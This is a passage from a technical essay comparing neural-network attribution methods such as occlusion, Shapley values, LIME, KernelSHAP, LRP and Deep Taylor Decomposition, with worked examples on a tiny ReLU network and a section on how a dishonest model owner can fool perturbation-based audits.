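Perturbation methods use only a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however different their layers are. But the analyst has to decide how to alter the inputs and run the network on the altered versions. Sankarapu and colleagues criticize such methods for giving approximate values. Some do, while others give exact ones, and the example network is small enough to show where the error arises.

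### Removing one input

Occlusion replaces one input, or one patch of an image, with a neutral value such as zero and records how much the output drops. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, write u(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S keep their values. If D is the full set of inputs, the occlusion score of input i is

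a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

In the example at (1, 1), the output is 1 if at least one input is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either input alone therefore gives it a score of 1 − 1 = 0, but removing both at once gives the pair a score of 1 − 0 = 1.

The score is exactly the effect of setting x1 to 0 in this network on this input, and measuring it takes one extra run. It misleads only when read as a measure of something else, such as whether x1 helped to produce the output. In Hall's terms, occlusion measures dependence and can miss production. An analyst could also start with neither input and add one, which gives each input a score of 1 − 0 = 1. This score is also exact, but it measures the effect of a different intervention.

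The same procedure works on hidden units. Covert and colleagues point out that feature removal can explain any function that accommodates missing inputs, and the last layer of the example is a function of h1 and h2. Setting h1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to −1, so h1 scores 2. Setting h2 to 0 raises y to 2, so h2 scores −1. The 0-rule gives the hidden units the same scores because the output is h1 − h2, and a term's contribution to a sum equals the effect of deleting it. At the input layer, the two methods agree only when inputs are removed one at a time. Both give each input a score of 0, but the 0-rule's scores for the pair add up to 0, while removing both inputs lowers y by 1.

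### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them here, imagine that the inputs arrive one after the other, and record how much each changes the output on arrival. If x1 arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, the output stays at 1. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so x1 gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so does x2. With d inputs the formula is

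φ_i = (1/d) · the sum over all sets S without i of [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that can be made from the other inputs. The values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output with every input removed.

A score of 0.5 is the exact average of two effects, 1 and 0, and no single intervention on this input produces an effect of 0.5. The average also hides whether an input is necessary or sufficient, which matters a lot for causal claims. In the "or" network, each input is sufficient but not necessary. The hidden unit h2, taken as a network of its own, computes "x1 and x2", so each input is necessary but not sufficient. There x1 changes nothing if it is added first and raises the output by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is again 0.5.

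*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the much broader claim that we can't deduce anything tangible about a decision function from an explanation of a single decision unless someone also guarantees that the function is simple or robust. A backward trace also explains a single decision, so this claim isn't a reason to prefer backward tracing to perturbation or surrogate methods.

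An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for all 2^d sets of d inputs, which is more than a million runs for 20 inputs, so software usually samples instead. If it drew n random orders in the example, the score of x1 would be the fraction of orders in which x1 came first, with a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 0.05 for 100 orders. This error comes from limiting the number of runs, and the Shapley value itself is still exactly defined. Some models don't need sampling. Covert and colleagues mention TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to calculate Shapley values in polynomial time.

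### Fitting a line

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known surrogate method. It creates many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. With b_0 as the intercept, LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise

the sum over sets S of π(S) · (b_0 + the sum of b_i for i in S − u(S))² + a penalty

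The weight π(S) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the penalty keeps the number of nonzero scores small. Without weights or a penalty, the best fit to the example's four cases is 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2.

| Inputs switched on | Network's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.25 |
| one | 1 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 |

The linear model outputs 1.25 instead of 1 even for the decision it is meant to explain. In *Explainable AI Methods*, Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022) object that LIME directly explains the surrogate's prediction, not the network's. One of them, Wojciech Samek, also helped to develop LRP, but the objection is correct. Removing x1 lowers the linear model's output by 0.5 but doesn't change the network's output.

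The scores also depend on how the copies are weighted. LIME uses an exponential kernel, which weights a copy at distance D from the original by exp(−D/σ²), where the analyst chooses the width σ. Suppose the distance is the number of inputs that are off, and let w be the weight of a copy with one input off. Each score is then w/(1 + w), which is 0.44 for σ = 2, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. The analyst can get any score between 0 and 0.5 by changing σ, which is the same freedom that the γ-rule allows. But with LIME, the analyst can at least compare the surrogate with the network. At σ = 1, the linear model outputs 1.07 for the actual input, which is close to the network's output, but 0.53 with both inputs off, where the network outputs 0.

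Small details of the fit also change the scores. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) omits the intercept from the linear model, which raises each unweighted score from 0.5 to 0.67. For images, LIME switches off whole segments, and Chockler and colleagues note that a poor segmentation gives poor explanations.

LIME also has sampling error, because with many features it can fit only a sample of the possible copies. If it drew ten random copies in the example, there would be a 5.6% chance that none had both inputs off. A linear model fitted to the other three cases would be flat, so both scores would drop to 0. Holzinger and colleagues warn that this kind of randomness can produce different explanations for the same input.

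KernelSHAP fits the same type of linear model but uses weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values. A copy with k of d inputs switched on gets a weight proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

When k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the linear model has to match the network exactly. In the example, the intercept must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 1, so the best fit gives each input a coefficient of 0.5. With one input on, the linear model outputs 0.5 instead of 1, which is a larger misfit than any in the unweighted LIME fit. The coefficients are still exactly the Shapley values. This misfit is not an error in the scores here, because KernelSHAP uses the linear model only to calculate the Shapley values. Its only error relative to those values comes from sampling.

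### What replaces a missing input

Covert and colleagues show that 26 methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, differ only in three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion and KernelSHAP both measure the model's prediction. Occlusion removes features one at a time by setting each to zero, while KernelSHAP removes features by averaging over values from the data and summarises the results as Shapley values. The three choices are independent, so analysts can combine them freely.

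The choice of replacement value has a large effect on the scores. The scores above replace missing values with zero, but KernelSHAP's software draws them from the dataset by default. If x1 and x2 are independent and each is 1 half the time, the average output with both missing is 0.75, and the Shapley values drop from 0.5 to 0.125 each. Neither set of scores is more accurate, because the first compares the decision with an all-zero input and the second with an average one.

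Some replacements don't fully remove the information in the input they replace. Several image methods blur the pixels, for example, but Covert and colleagues note that a large object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

When features are correlated, the analyst also has to decide whether to preserve the correlation. Marginal removal ignores it and draws values for the missing features from the dataset without regard to the remaining ones, while conditional removal draws only values that occur together with the remaining features. Dominik Janzing and colleagues discuss the same choice but call marginal removal "interventional".

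Suppose a network predicts slow traffic from rain alone and ignores a second input, which records whether the road is wet. Let both inputs be 1 on half the days and always equal each other. On a rainy day the Shapley values are:

| Removal | Rain | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional removal gives the wet road half the credit even though the network never uses it, because a wet road reveals that it rained. Marginal removal gives the wet road 0, but does so by running the network on rainy days with dry roads, which never occur in the data.

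Marginal removal is the right choice for a causal claim about the network because, like an intervention, it sets the inputs and leaves the network's equations unchanged. Conditional removal relies on what one input reveals about another. According to Covert and colleagues, the original SHAP paper instead proposed conditional removal and treated marginal removal as a practical approximation to it.

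Covert and colleagues write that a method presented as having a special "causal objective" is causal in the same sense as every other method they describe. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the extended version of their paper, treats feature removal as subtractive counterfactual reasoning, which means asking what would have happened without something. Calling perturbation methods "causal" is therefore at least as justified as calling backward tracing causal, because perturbation methods carry out interventions and backward tracing doesn't.

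### Fooling LIME and SHAP

These methods run a network on inputs that never occur, which also gives a dishonest owner a way to fool them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes such attacks.

Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's group, coded 1 or 2, and a positive income. It rejects every real applicant from group 1. But the lender has added a check for impossible records. If either entry is 0, the model ignores the group and rejects whenever an income is present. An auditor now examines the rejection of an applicant from group 1 and removes features by setting them to 0:

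| Record | Rejected? |
|---|---|
| group and income present | yes |
| group removed | yes |
| income removed | no |
| both removed | no |

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME without its penalty all give income a score of 1 and group a score of 0. The auditor has used all four cases, so there is no sampling error, and LIME's linear model fits them perfectly. Each score is the true effect of an intervention on the model. Yet changing the group from 1 to 2 would reverse the decision for every real applicant in group 1, and changing the income would make no difference.

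The auditor can instead replace removed values with those of real applicants. If each group contains half the applicants and every combination of group and income occurs, the Shapley values become 0.5 for group and 0 for income, which exposes the lender. But when the features are correlated, marginal removal again creates records that never occur, and a better check could detect them. Conditional removal avoids such records but can credit features that the model does not use.

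Another remedy is to train the model with missing values, so that it learns to treat a zero as missing information. Covert and colleagues describe a method of this kind, which would partly satisfy Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. But it requires cooperation from the model's owner, who in this case is cheating.

A backward trace has the advantage of using only the real record, so the lender can't manipulate it with the check for impossible records. But LRP can give equivalent networks different scores, so an owner who knows which propagation rule the auditor uses could rewrite the layers to change the trace without changing any output.

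### Gradients as approximations

Han and colleagues also question whether working backward through a network is an alternative to approximating it. They prove that eight methods all do the same thing, which they call local function approximation. Four of the methods perturb the input: LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds random noise. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In each case the scores are the coefficients of the linear model g that minimises the average of a loss ℓ over altered copies of the input:

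g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over alterations ξ

The methods differ in which alterations they use and in whether the loss compares the two models' outputs or their gradients. The plain gradient is the limit as the alterations shrink to zero.

To check the proofs, Han and colleagues explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases, using both standard software for seven of the methods and their own general procedure. For a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of countries, each method's scores were closest to those from the matching version of the procedure.

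The example illustrates their theorem on the limits of such methods. For any linear model, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the network, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 2. Any linear model must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the four cases. In general, an explanation that fits well for one set of alterations will fit badly for another, unless the network is as simple as the surrogate.

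Changing an input slightly and removing it completely can each miss effects that the other reveals. In the example, the gradient at (1, 1) is 0. A linear model with this slope is exact for small changes but wrong by 1 when both inputs are off. In a network that computes sin(πx), occlusion is the method that misses the effect. The output is 0 at x = 1 and still 0 after occlusion sets x to 0, so the score is 0, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Han and colleagues use functions of this type to show that on/off methods can be unreliable for continuous inputs.

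Han and colleagues exclude LRP, along with DeepLIFT, from the eight methods because its scores can depend on how a network computes a function and not only on which function it computes. But this exclusion can't apply to every LRP rule. In a ReLU network, the 0-rule gives inputs the same scores as gradient times input, which is one of the eight. The simplest backward trace is therefore a local approximation of the network, even though software computes it exactly and without sampling.

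The defender has a harder choice with the other rules, which depart from gradient times input. If a rule's scores match some approximation, then tracing can itself be a way of approximating. If they match none, the scores still lack an estimand, so no set of alterations could show them to be wrong. The contrast between "computed from the network" and "approximate" therefore confuses whether software computes a score exactly with whether the score correctly predicts what the network will do.

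### Explanations as sufficient sets

Chockler, Kelly, Kroening and Sun define explanation before looking for a method. In their tool ReX, an explanation of an image's label is a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the label when every other pixel is masked. Minimal means that no smaller set within it is sufficient.

This definition handles overdetermination better than a single list of scores can. If the label in the example is "y is at least 1" and masking sets an input to 0, then {x1} and {x2} are each an explanation. The pair {x1, x2} is sufficient but not minimal. In the "and" network, the pair is the only explanation, so a person who sees all the explanations can tell the two networks apart.

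Chockler and colleagues also give each pixel a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. Each input therefore has a responsibility of 1 in the "or" network and ½ in the "and" network.

Finding such explanations exactly is intractable. Even checking whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. ReX therefore searches by perturbation. It divides the image into four random rectangles, tests every combination of them, subdivides the rectangles that matter, and repeats this from 20 random starting partitions by default. It then ranks the pixels by their average responsibility and adds them in that order until the network returns the original label. The resulting set is always sufficient, because ReX has tested it on the network, but it may not be minimal.

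ReX's ranking formula doesn't match the definition of responsibility. For each rectangle, ReX looks for the smallest number k of other rectangles it has to mask before masking this one changes the label, and scores the rectangle 1/(k + 1). In the "or" network, it has to mask the other input first, so k is 1 and each input scores ½. In the "and" network, k is 0, so each input scores 1.

| Score of each input at (1, 1) | "x1 or x2" | "x1 and x2" |
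|---|---|---|
| occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME without weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReX responsibility, by definition | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReX responsibility, by the printed algorithm | 0.5 | 1 |

This reverses the order of the two networks, but the harm is limited because the ranking only guides the search. In the "or" network, ReX would still add one input, find that the label returns, and stop with a correct explanation.

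In experiments by Chockler and colleagues with ResNet50 and a standard collection of photographs, the sets of pixels that ReX found covered 4% of the image on average. To compare other methods, the researchers ranked pixels by each method's scores and added them in the same way. This took 11% of the image with LIME's scores, 39% with LRP's and 77% with KernelSHAP's. A high LRP score, at least with default settings, was therefore a poor guide to which few pixels were sufficient. The comparison doesn't show that LRP's scores are wrong, because the researchers ran the other tools with default settings and measured what their own tool, ReX, searches for. Many images also had more than one explanation. In a picture of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels that were each enough for the label.

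Part of an image can be sufficient for a network to assign the same label, but with very little confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a sufficient explanation with a confidence of only 0.04. The paper also looks for explanations that restore the original confidence, and in one case this required 82% of the image.

Chockler and colleagues prove that their definition agrees with the theory of actual causality, but the proof concerns the fully masked image, which they assume gets a different label from the original. Under that assumption, a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the fully masked image not having the original label. In the example, this means starting from (0, 0), where switching on either input changes the output, rather than from (1, 1), the only point where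 the output is overdetermined.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the general definition of an actual cause, which also applies to the original input. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing them, while holding some other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, would change the outcome, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. If the model of the network contains only inputs and an output, neither input at (1, 1) meets this definition alone, but the two together do. By Halpern's convention, part of a cause is also a cause, so each input counts as one.

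The answer changes if the hidden units count as variables. If h2 is held at its actual value of 1 and x1 is set to 0, h1 drops to 1 and y drops to 0, so x1 alone is an actual cause of the output. ReX can't perform this test, because it treats the network as a black box. Access to the inside of a network can therefore change which inputs count as causes, as defenders of backward tracing would hope, but finding this out takes an intervention. The test can also count inputs as causes when they aren't. Like Lewis's analysis, it makes x1 a cause of the constant zero in a network that computes h1 − h1.

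## What can be proved about backward traces

Under narrow conditions, a backward trace provably equals the exact effect of an intervention. Most popular propagation rules don't meet these conditions.

### Linear layers and what comes after them

The last layer of the example network computes y = h1 − h2. At (1, 1), the 0-rule scores h1 at 2 and h2 at −1, and setting either unit to 0 lowers y by that unit's score. The same is true of every linear layer. If y = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + b, the 0-rule gives unit j a relevance of (w_j·h_j / y) · y = w_j·h_j, and setting h_j to 0 removes this term from the sum. Setting several units to 0 lowers y by the sum of their scores. An engineer could therefore prune such a layer using only the trace, as Sankarapu and colleagues suggest doing with whole networks.

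The guarantee covers only replacement by zero. If the engineer instead replaces h1 with its usual value of 1, y drops by 1 rather than 2.

The guarantee also fails once a nonlinearity lies between the unit and the output. Suppose the network ends with one more ReLU, so that y = ReLU(h1 − h2). At (1, 1) the output is still 1, and the 0-rule assigns the same relevances, 2 and −1, because it assigns no relevance to activation functions. But setting h1 to 0 now gives ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output falls by 1, half of what the relevance implies. Setting h2 to 0 still raises the output by 1, as its relevance implies, because the input to the final ReLU stays positive.

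A ReLU network behaves like a linear function as long as no unit switches on or off. The inputs that can be reached without such a switch form a linear region. In the original example, the linear region around (1, 1) is everything with x1 + x2 above 1, and y is 1 throughout. The 0-rule gives x1 a relevance of 0 there, which is the correct effect of lowering x1 to 0.5, or to 0, which lies on the edge of the region. But lowering x1 to −1 crosses the edge, and y falls to 0.

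### The 0-rule equals gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that in a ReLU network the 0-rule is the same as gradient times input, provided biases count toward each unit's total. The proof works backward from the output to show that every unit's relevance R_i equals a_i · g_i, where a_i is the unit's activation and g_i is the gradient of the output with respect to a_i.

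At the output, the relevance is y and the gradient is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every unit j in some layer. For a unit i in the layer below, the 0-rule gives

R_i = the sum over j of (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · g_j = a_i · the sum over j of w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · g_j

The ratio a_j / z_j is 1 when unit j is on, because a_j equals z_j, and 0 when it is off, because a_j is 0. These are also the slopes of ReLU in the two cases, so the last sum is the chain rule for g_i, which gives R_i = a_i · g_i. This argument holds only if z_j is not 0, because ReLU has no slope at 0.

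*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that software can therefore compute the rule as gradient times input. This involves no division, so it needs no stabiliser ε, whose size is somewhat arbitrary. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used the ε-rule with a fairly large ε of 0.1, and its scores still resembled gradient times input, with a smoother redistribution. DLBacktrace's default mode is also close to the 0-rule, so on a ReLU network its input scores should be close to a rescaled gradient times input.

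For other activation functions, the two methods give different scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the ε-rule follows the chain rule, but with the slope of each activation function replaced by its output divided by its input. This replacement can bring the scores closer to the effect of removing an input. The function tanh levels off near 1, so for a network that computes y = tanh(x) at x = 3, gradient times input is only 0.03. The 0-rule gives x a score of 0.995, which is exactly how much the output falls when x is set to 0. But if the network has a second input and computes y = tanh(x1 + x2), the 0-rule at (3, 3) gives each input a score of 0.5, while setting either one to 0 lowers the output by only 0.005.

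A gradient also describes a very small intervention. If an analyst dims a pixel by 1% and no unit switches on or off, the output falls by 1% of the pixel's gradient times input. In a ReLU network, the 0-rule's score equals gradient times input, so it is a hundred times the effect of that dimming. This trace therefore has a causal estimand, since it satisfies reading (b) for small changes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation is exact when the whole change stays inside one linear region.

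Gradient times input can also fail completely. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. A hidden ReLU is on in the first case and off in the second. At (−1, −1) both gradients are 0, so gradient times input assigns both inputs 0, even though changing them from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4. DeepLIFT, with (0, 0) as its baseline, attributes −0.13 of that change to one input and −0.27 to the other.

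The researchers found the same problem in a network that detected two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, in stretches of DNA. In the one sequence they show, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. This is weak evidence because it is a single example from the developers of DeepLIFT, but the theory predicts this failure for units that have switched off.

DeepLIFT comes with a proof that its scores add up to the exact effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline. The proof doesn't cover individual scores. In the original example, each input gets 0.5, although replacing either one alone changes nothing.

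### Deep Taylor Decomposition

The γ-rule and the z-plus rule are not gradient times input, so they need another justification. Several of the people who developed LRP proposed one in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It starts from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + the sum over i of (gradient i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

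If x̃ is a root, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum add up to f(x), and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. According to the paper, the one remaining free variable is the choice of root point.

A whole network may not have a suitable root. The theorem is exact for a ReLU network only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. In the example, the output is 1 everywhere in the region around (1, 1), so that region contains no root. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore applies the theorem to one layer at a time and searches for roots of single units.

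The unit h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and reaches 0 anywhere on the line x1 + x2 = 1. Each point on that line is a possible root:

| Root point for h2 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | −1 | 2 |

For all three roots, the inputs' shares add up to the unit's activation of 1. The z-plus rule corresponds to the first root, and the γ-rule corresponds to moving from the input to the line in a direction that depends on γ. With the first two roots, each share also equals the effect of moving that input alone to its value at the root. For example, setting x1 to 0.5 lowers h2 by 0.5. This doesn't hold for the third root, where x2 has a share of 2 but setting it to −1 lowers h2 by only 1.

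A problem arises when the trace adds up shares from different units, because those units can use different comparison values for the same input. The z-plus root for h1 is (0, 0), so x1 has a comparison value of 0 there, but 0.5 in h2. Using the 0-rule for the last layer and the z-plus rule below it gives x1 a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is exactly how much y would fall if h1 received x1 = 0 while h2 received x1 = 0.5. It is a legitimate path-specific effect, but someone looking at a heatmap is unlikely to be asking about it.

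Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined the theory because z-plus traces can be almost independent of a network's deeper layers. They proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where a root is valid. The root must still lie where the rest of the network, from that layer up, has the same gradient as at the actual input. In the example, the z-plus root (0, 0) for h1 violates this condition, because h2 is on at (1, 1) and off at (0, 0).

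Sixt and Landgraf also tested a three-layer network with random weights on 1,000 random inputs. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. In another check, 13.85% of the roots gave exactly the same network output as the input, so comparing the two can't explain the output. These results show that nothing in the method keeps roots in the right region, which is what Sixt and Landgraf set out to show, but because the network was untrained, they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

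The original theory recommended biases of zero or less so that the origin would be a root. That isn't enough for the unit h2, which has a bias of −1. It is 0 at the origin, but its gradient there is also 0, so a Taylor approximation from the origin gives h2 = 0 at (1, 1) instead of 1.

Sixt and Landgraf's main results concern what happens when the root is valid. If each layer's root stays the same for small changes in the layer's input, the whole recursion collapses to

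R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient at x · (x − x̃)

If the root is zero and has no relevance, Deep Taylor Decomposition reduces to gradient times input. The method was supposed to produce something more stable than the gradient, so this equivalence removes much of the reason for using it.

If the root moves when the input moves, the theory permits too much. Take a chain of single units in which an activation a has relevance a − ã, where ã is the root. To pass this relevance further down, the method has to differentiate it with respect to a. Suppose a is 2 and the root is 1. All of the following roots fit:

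| Root as a function of a | Root at a = 2 | Slope of a − ã |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a − 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2a − 3 | 1 | −1 |

The relevance at this unit is 1 in every row, yet the unit below can receive positive, zero or negative relevance. The difference comes entirely from where the root would have been for activations that never occurred. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

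In practice, software avoids differentiating the roots by assuming that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. This assumption fails in the example. Under the z-plus rule, h1 has a relevance of 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), but its activation is 2 at the first point and 1.5 at the second. The constant would have to be ½ at the first point and ⅔ at the second, even though the same units are on at both. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add a higher-order derivative.

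In practice, people use only the few roots that correspond to named rules. Justifying a rule then requires a reason for choosing its root, and Deep Taylor Decomposition has no set of axioms that singles one out, as game theory has for Shapley values. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a later overview of LRP by its developers recommends asking the recipient which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. That's sensible advice about communication, but it doesn't fit well with the claim by Holzinger and colleagues that LRP's theoretical basis makes it trustworthy.

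### Two networks with the same outputs

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017, asked that an attribution method satisfy implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, the method must give them the same scores. Here is a second way to build the example:

k = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
y = 1 − k

When both inputs are zero or more, this network gives the same output as the first one. The two differ only when x1 + x2 is negative, where the first outputs 0 and this one outputs a negative number. At (1, 1), k is 0, and the output of 1 comes from the constant in the last layer. If biases are counted, the z-plus rule assigns all of the relevance to that constant and none to the inputs.

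| Score of each input at (1, 1) | h1 − h2 | 1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0-rule, gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z-plus rule | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values depend only on the function, so each is guaranteed to give the same result for both networks. DeepLIFT also gives the same result here because both networks have a single hidden layer.

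If a trace is supposed to measure the effects of inputs, the disagreement is a fault. An intervention on x1 within the shared range changes both networks' outputs by the same amount, so 0.5 and 0 can't both be correct, whichever intervention we choose as the estimand. This is true even though each score follows exactly from its network's own weights.

If a trace is meant to show the mechanism, the disagreement is appropriate. In the first network, the inputs raise h1, and h1 raises the output. In the second, the inputs keep k switched off, which would otherwise cancel the constant. This is Hall's double prevention, where the output depends on the inputs although they contribute nothing to the sum that produces it. Interventions on the hidden units confirm that the mechanisms differ. Setting h1 to 0 in the first network lowers the output to −1, but setting k to 0 in the second changes nothing,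 because k is already 0.

A defender therefore can't claim that the same heatmap shows both how the network computed its decision and which inputs the decision depended on. Someone who accepts the first, mechanistic reading has to give up the claim that a score of 0 means the decision didn't depend on the input. A loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs the second reading. An engineer who wants to edit the network may well prefer the mechanistic one.

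### Traces as games between two players

*Playing the Network Backward* gives several backward-tracing rules a common mathematical form. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network is the value of a two-player game. In the game, a token moves from the output toward the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop and receive nothing, or continue, receive the unit's bias and send the token to a unit below. The larger a weight, the more likely the token is to follow it, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A player continues only if continuing is worth more than 0, so the choice has the same effect as ReLU.

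Later payoffs are also multiplied by the total size of the weights at each unit. In the example at (1, 1), the token moves from y to h1 or h2 with probability ½ each, then to x1 or x2 with probability ½ each, and each step has a factor of 2. The route through h1 reaches x1 with a weight of ½ · ½ · 2 · 2 = 1, and it is then the first player's turn. The route through h2 also reaches x1 with a weight of 1, but it is then the opponent's turn.

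The paper proves that the first player's weight minus the opponent's always equals the gradient, which here is 1 − 1 = 0. The two weights are more informative separately, because they match the path-specific effects of setting x1 to 0 for one hidden unit at a time, which were +1 and −1.

A second game, in which the players choose the next unit themselves and earn a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, produces the αβ-rule. The payoff for moving to a unit is the logarithm of its contribution. When the bonus has a weight of 1, the best strategy is to choose each unit with probability proportional to its contribution, which is how LRP shares out relevance. The numbers α and β weight the routes with positive and negative contributions, respectively. This result advances the theory because Deep Taylor Decomposition had justified only the z-plus rule and left the general αβ-rule as an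 open problem.

Except for ties at units with zero activation, both games have a unique equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The rules are still as much a choice as before, because the network does not determine the weight of the bonus, called the temperature. If two units contribute 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. In the version that the paper uses for tuning, a temperature of 0.5 gives them ⅘ and ⅕. Each temperature has a unique trace, just as each value of γ does.

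*Playing the Network Backward* describes its results as representation theorems, "not mechanistic inevitabilities", and acknowledges that the architecture doesn't determine a single game. The researchers tried 2,021 configurations of their own and rival methods, then selected one setting of each method for how well its scores fell on the object in the picture and another for faithfulness. They had settings to choose from because the network doesn't determine a single explanation. The exact results also require ReLU networks or, for attention, weights that stay constant during the backward pass.

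### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model from one feature's score. The user might want to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the average output for the baseline.
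- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

It also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

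Suppose the user has a test that reads the score and decides between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. Under the assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

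specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof builds pairs of models that receive the same score but behave differently where it matters. With one feature, an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0, such a pair is

f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. But f is rising at x = 1, while g peaked at x = 0.5 and is falling. Since x is the only feature, a complete method must assign it a relevance of 1 in both cases.

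| At x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| effect of raising x slightly | output rises | output falls |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z-plus rule | 1 | 1 |
| 0-rule, biases counted | 1 | −1 |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP is complete and linear, and that Integrated Gradients is linear in general and complete under mild conditions. They don't discuss LRP or DeepLIFT, but both can be checked against the definitions of completeness and linearity. DeepLIFT is complete, and it is linear if each feature has its own branch of the network and the branches meet only in a final sum. The models in the proof can take this form, so the theorem applies to DeepLIFT on such networks.

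The result doesn't apply to the 0-rule. In a network with biases, the biases keep part of the relevance, so the input scores don't add up as completeness requires. Without biases the scores do add up, relative to a baseline of zero, but a network with a single input can then change slope only at zero. It therefore can't represent g, and the assumption about rich models fails.

The theorem as worded doesn't cover versions of LRP that pass all relevance down to the inputs, because their scores add up to the output itself and they have no explicit baseline. The counterexample still applies to them, because its single input must receive all of the output, which is 1 for both f and g. The z-plus rule gives the same scores for f and g because neither has a positive bias that could absorb relevance. The αβ-rule with α = 2 doesn't conserve relevance in these networks, so the theorem doesn't settle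 its case.

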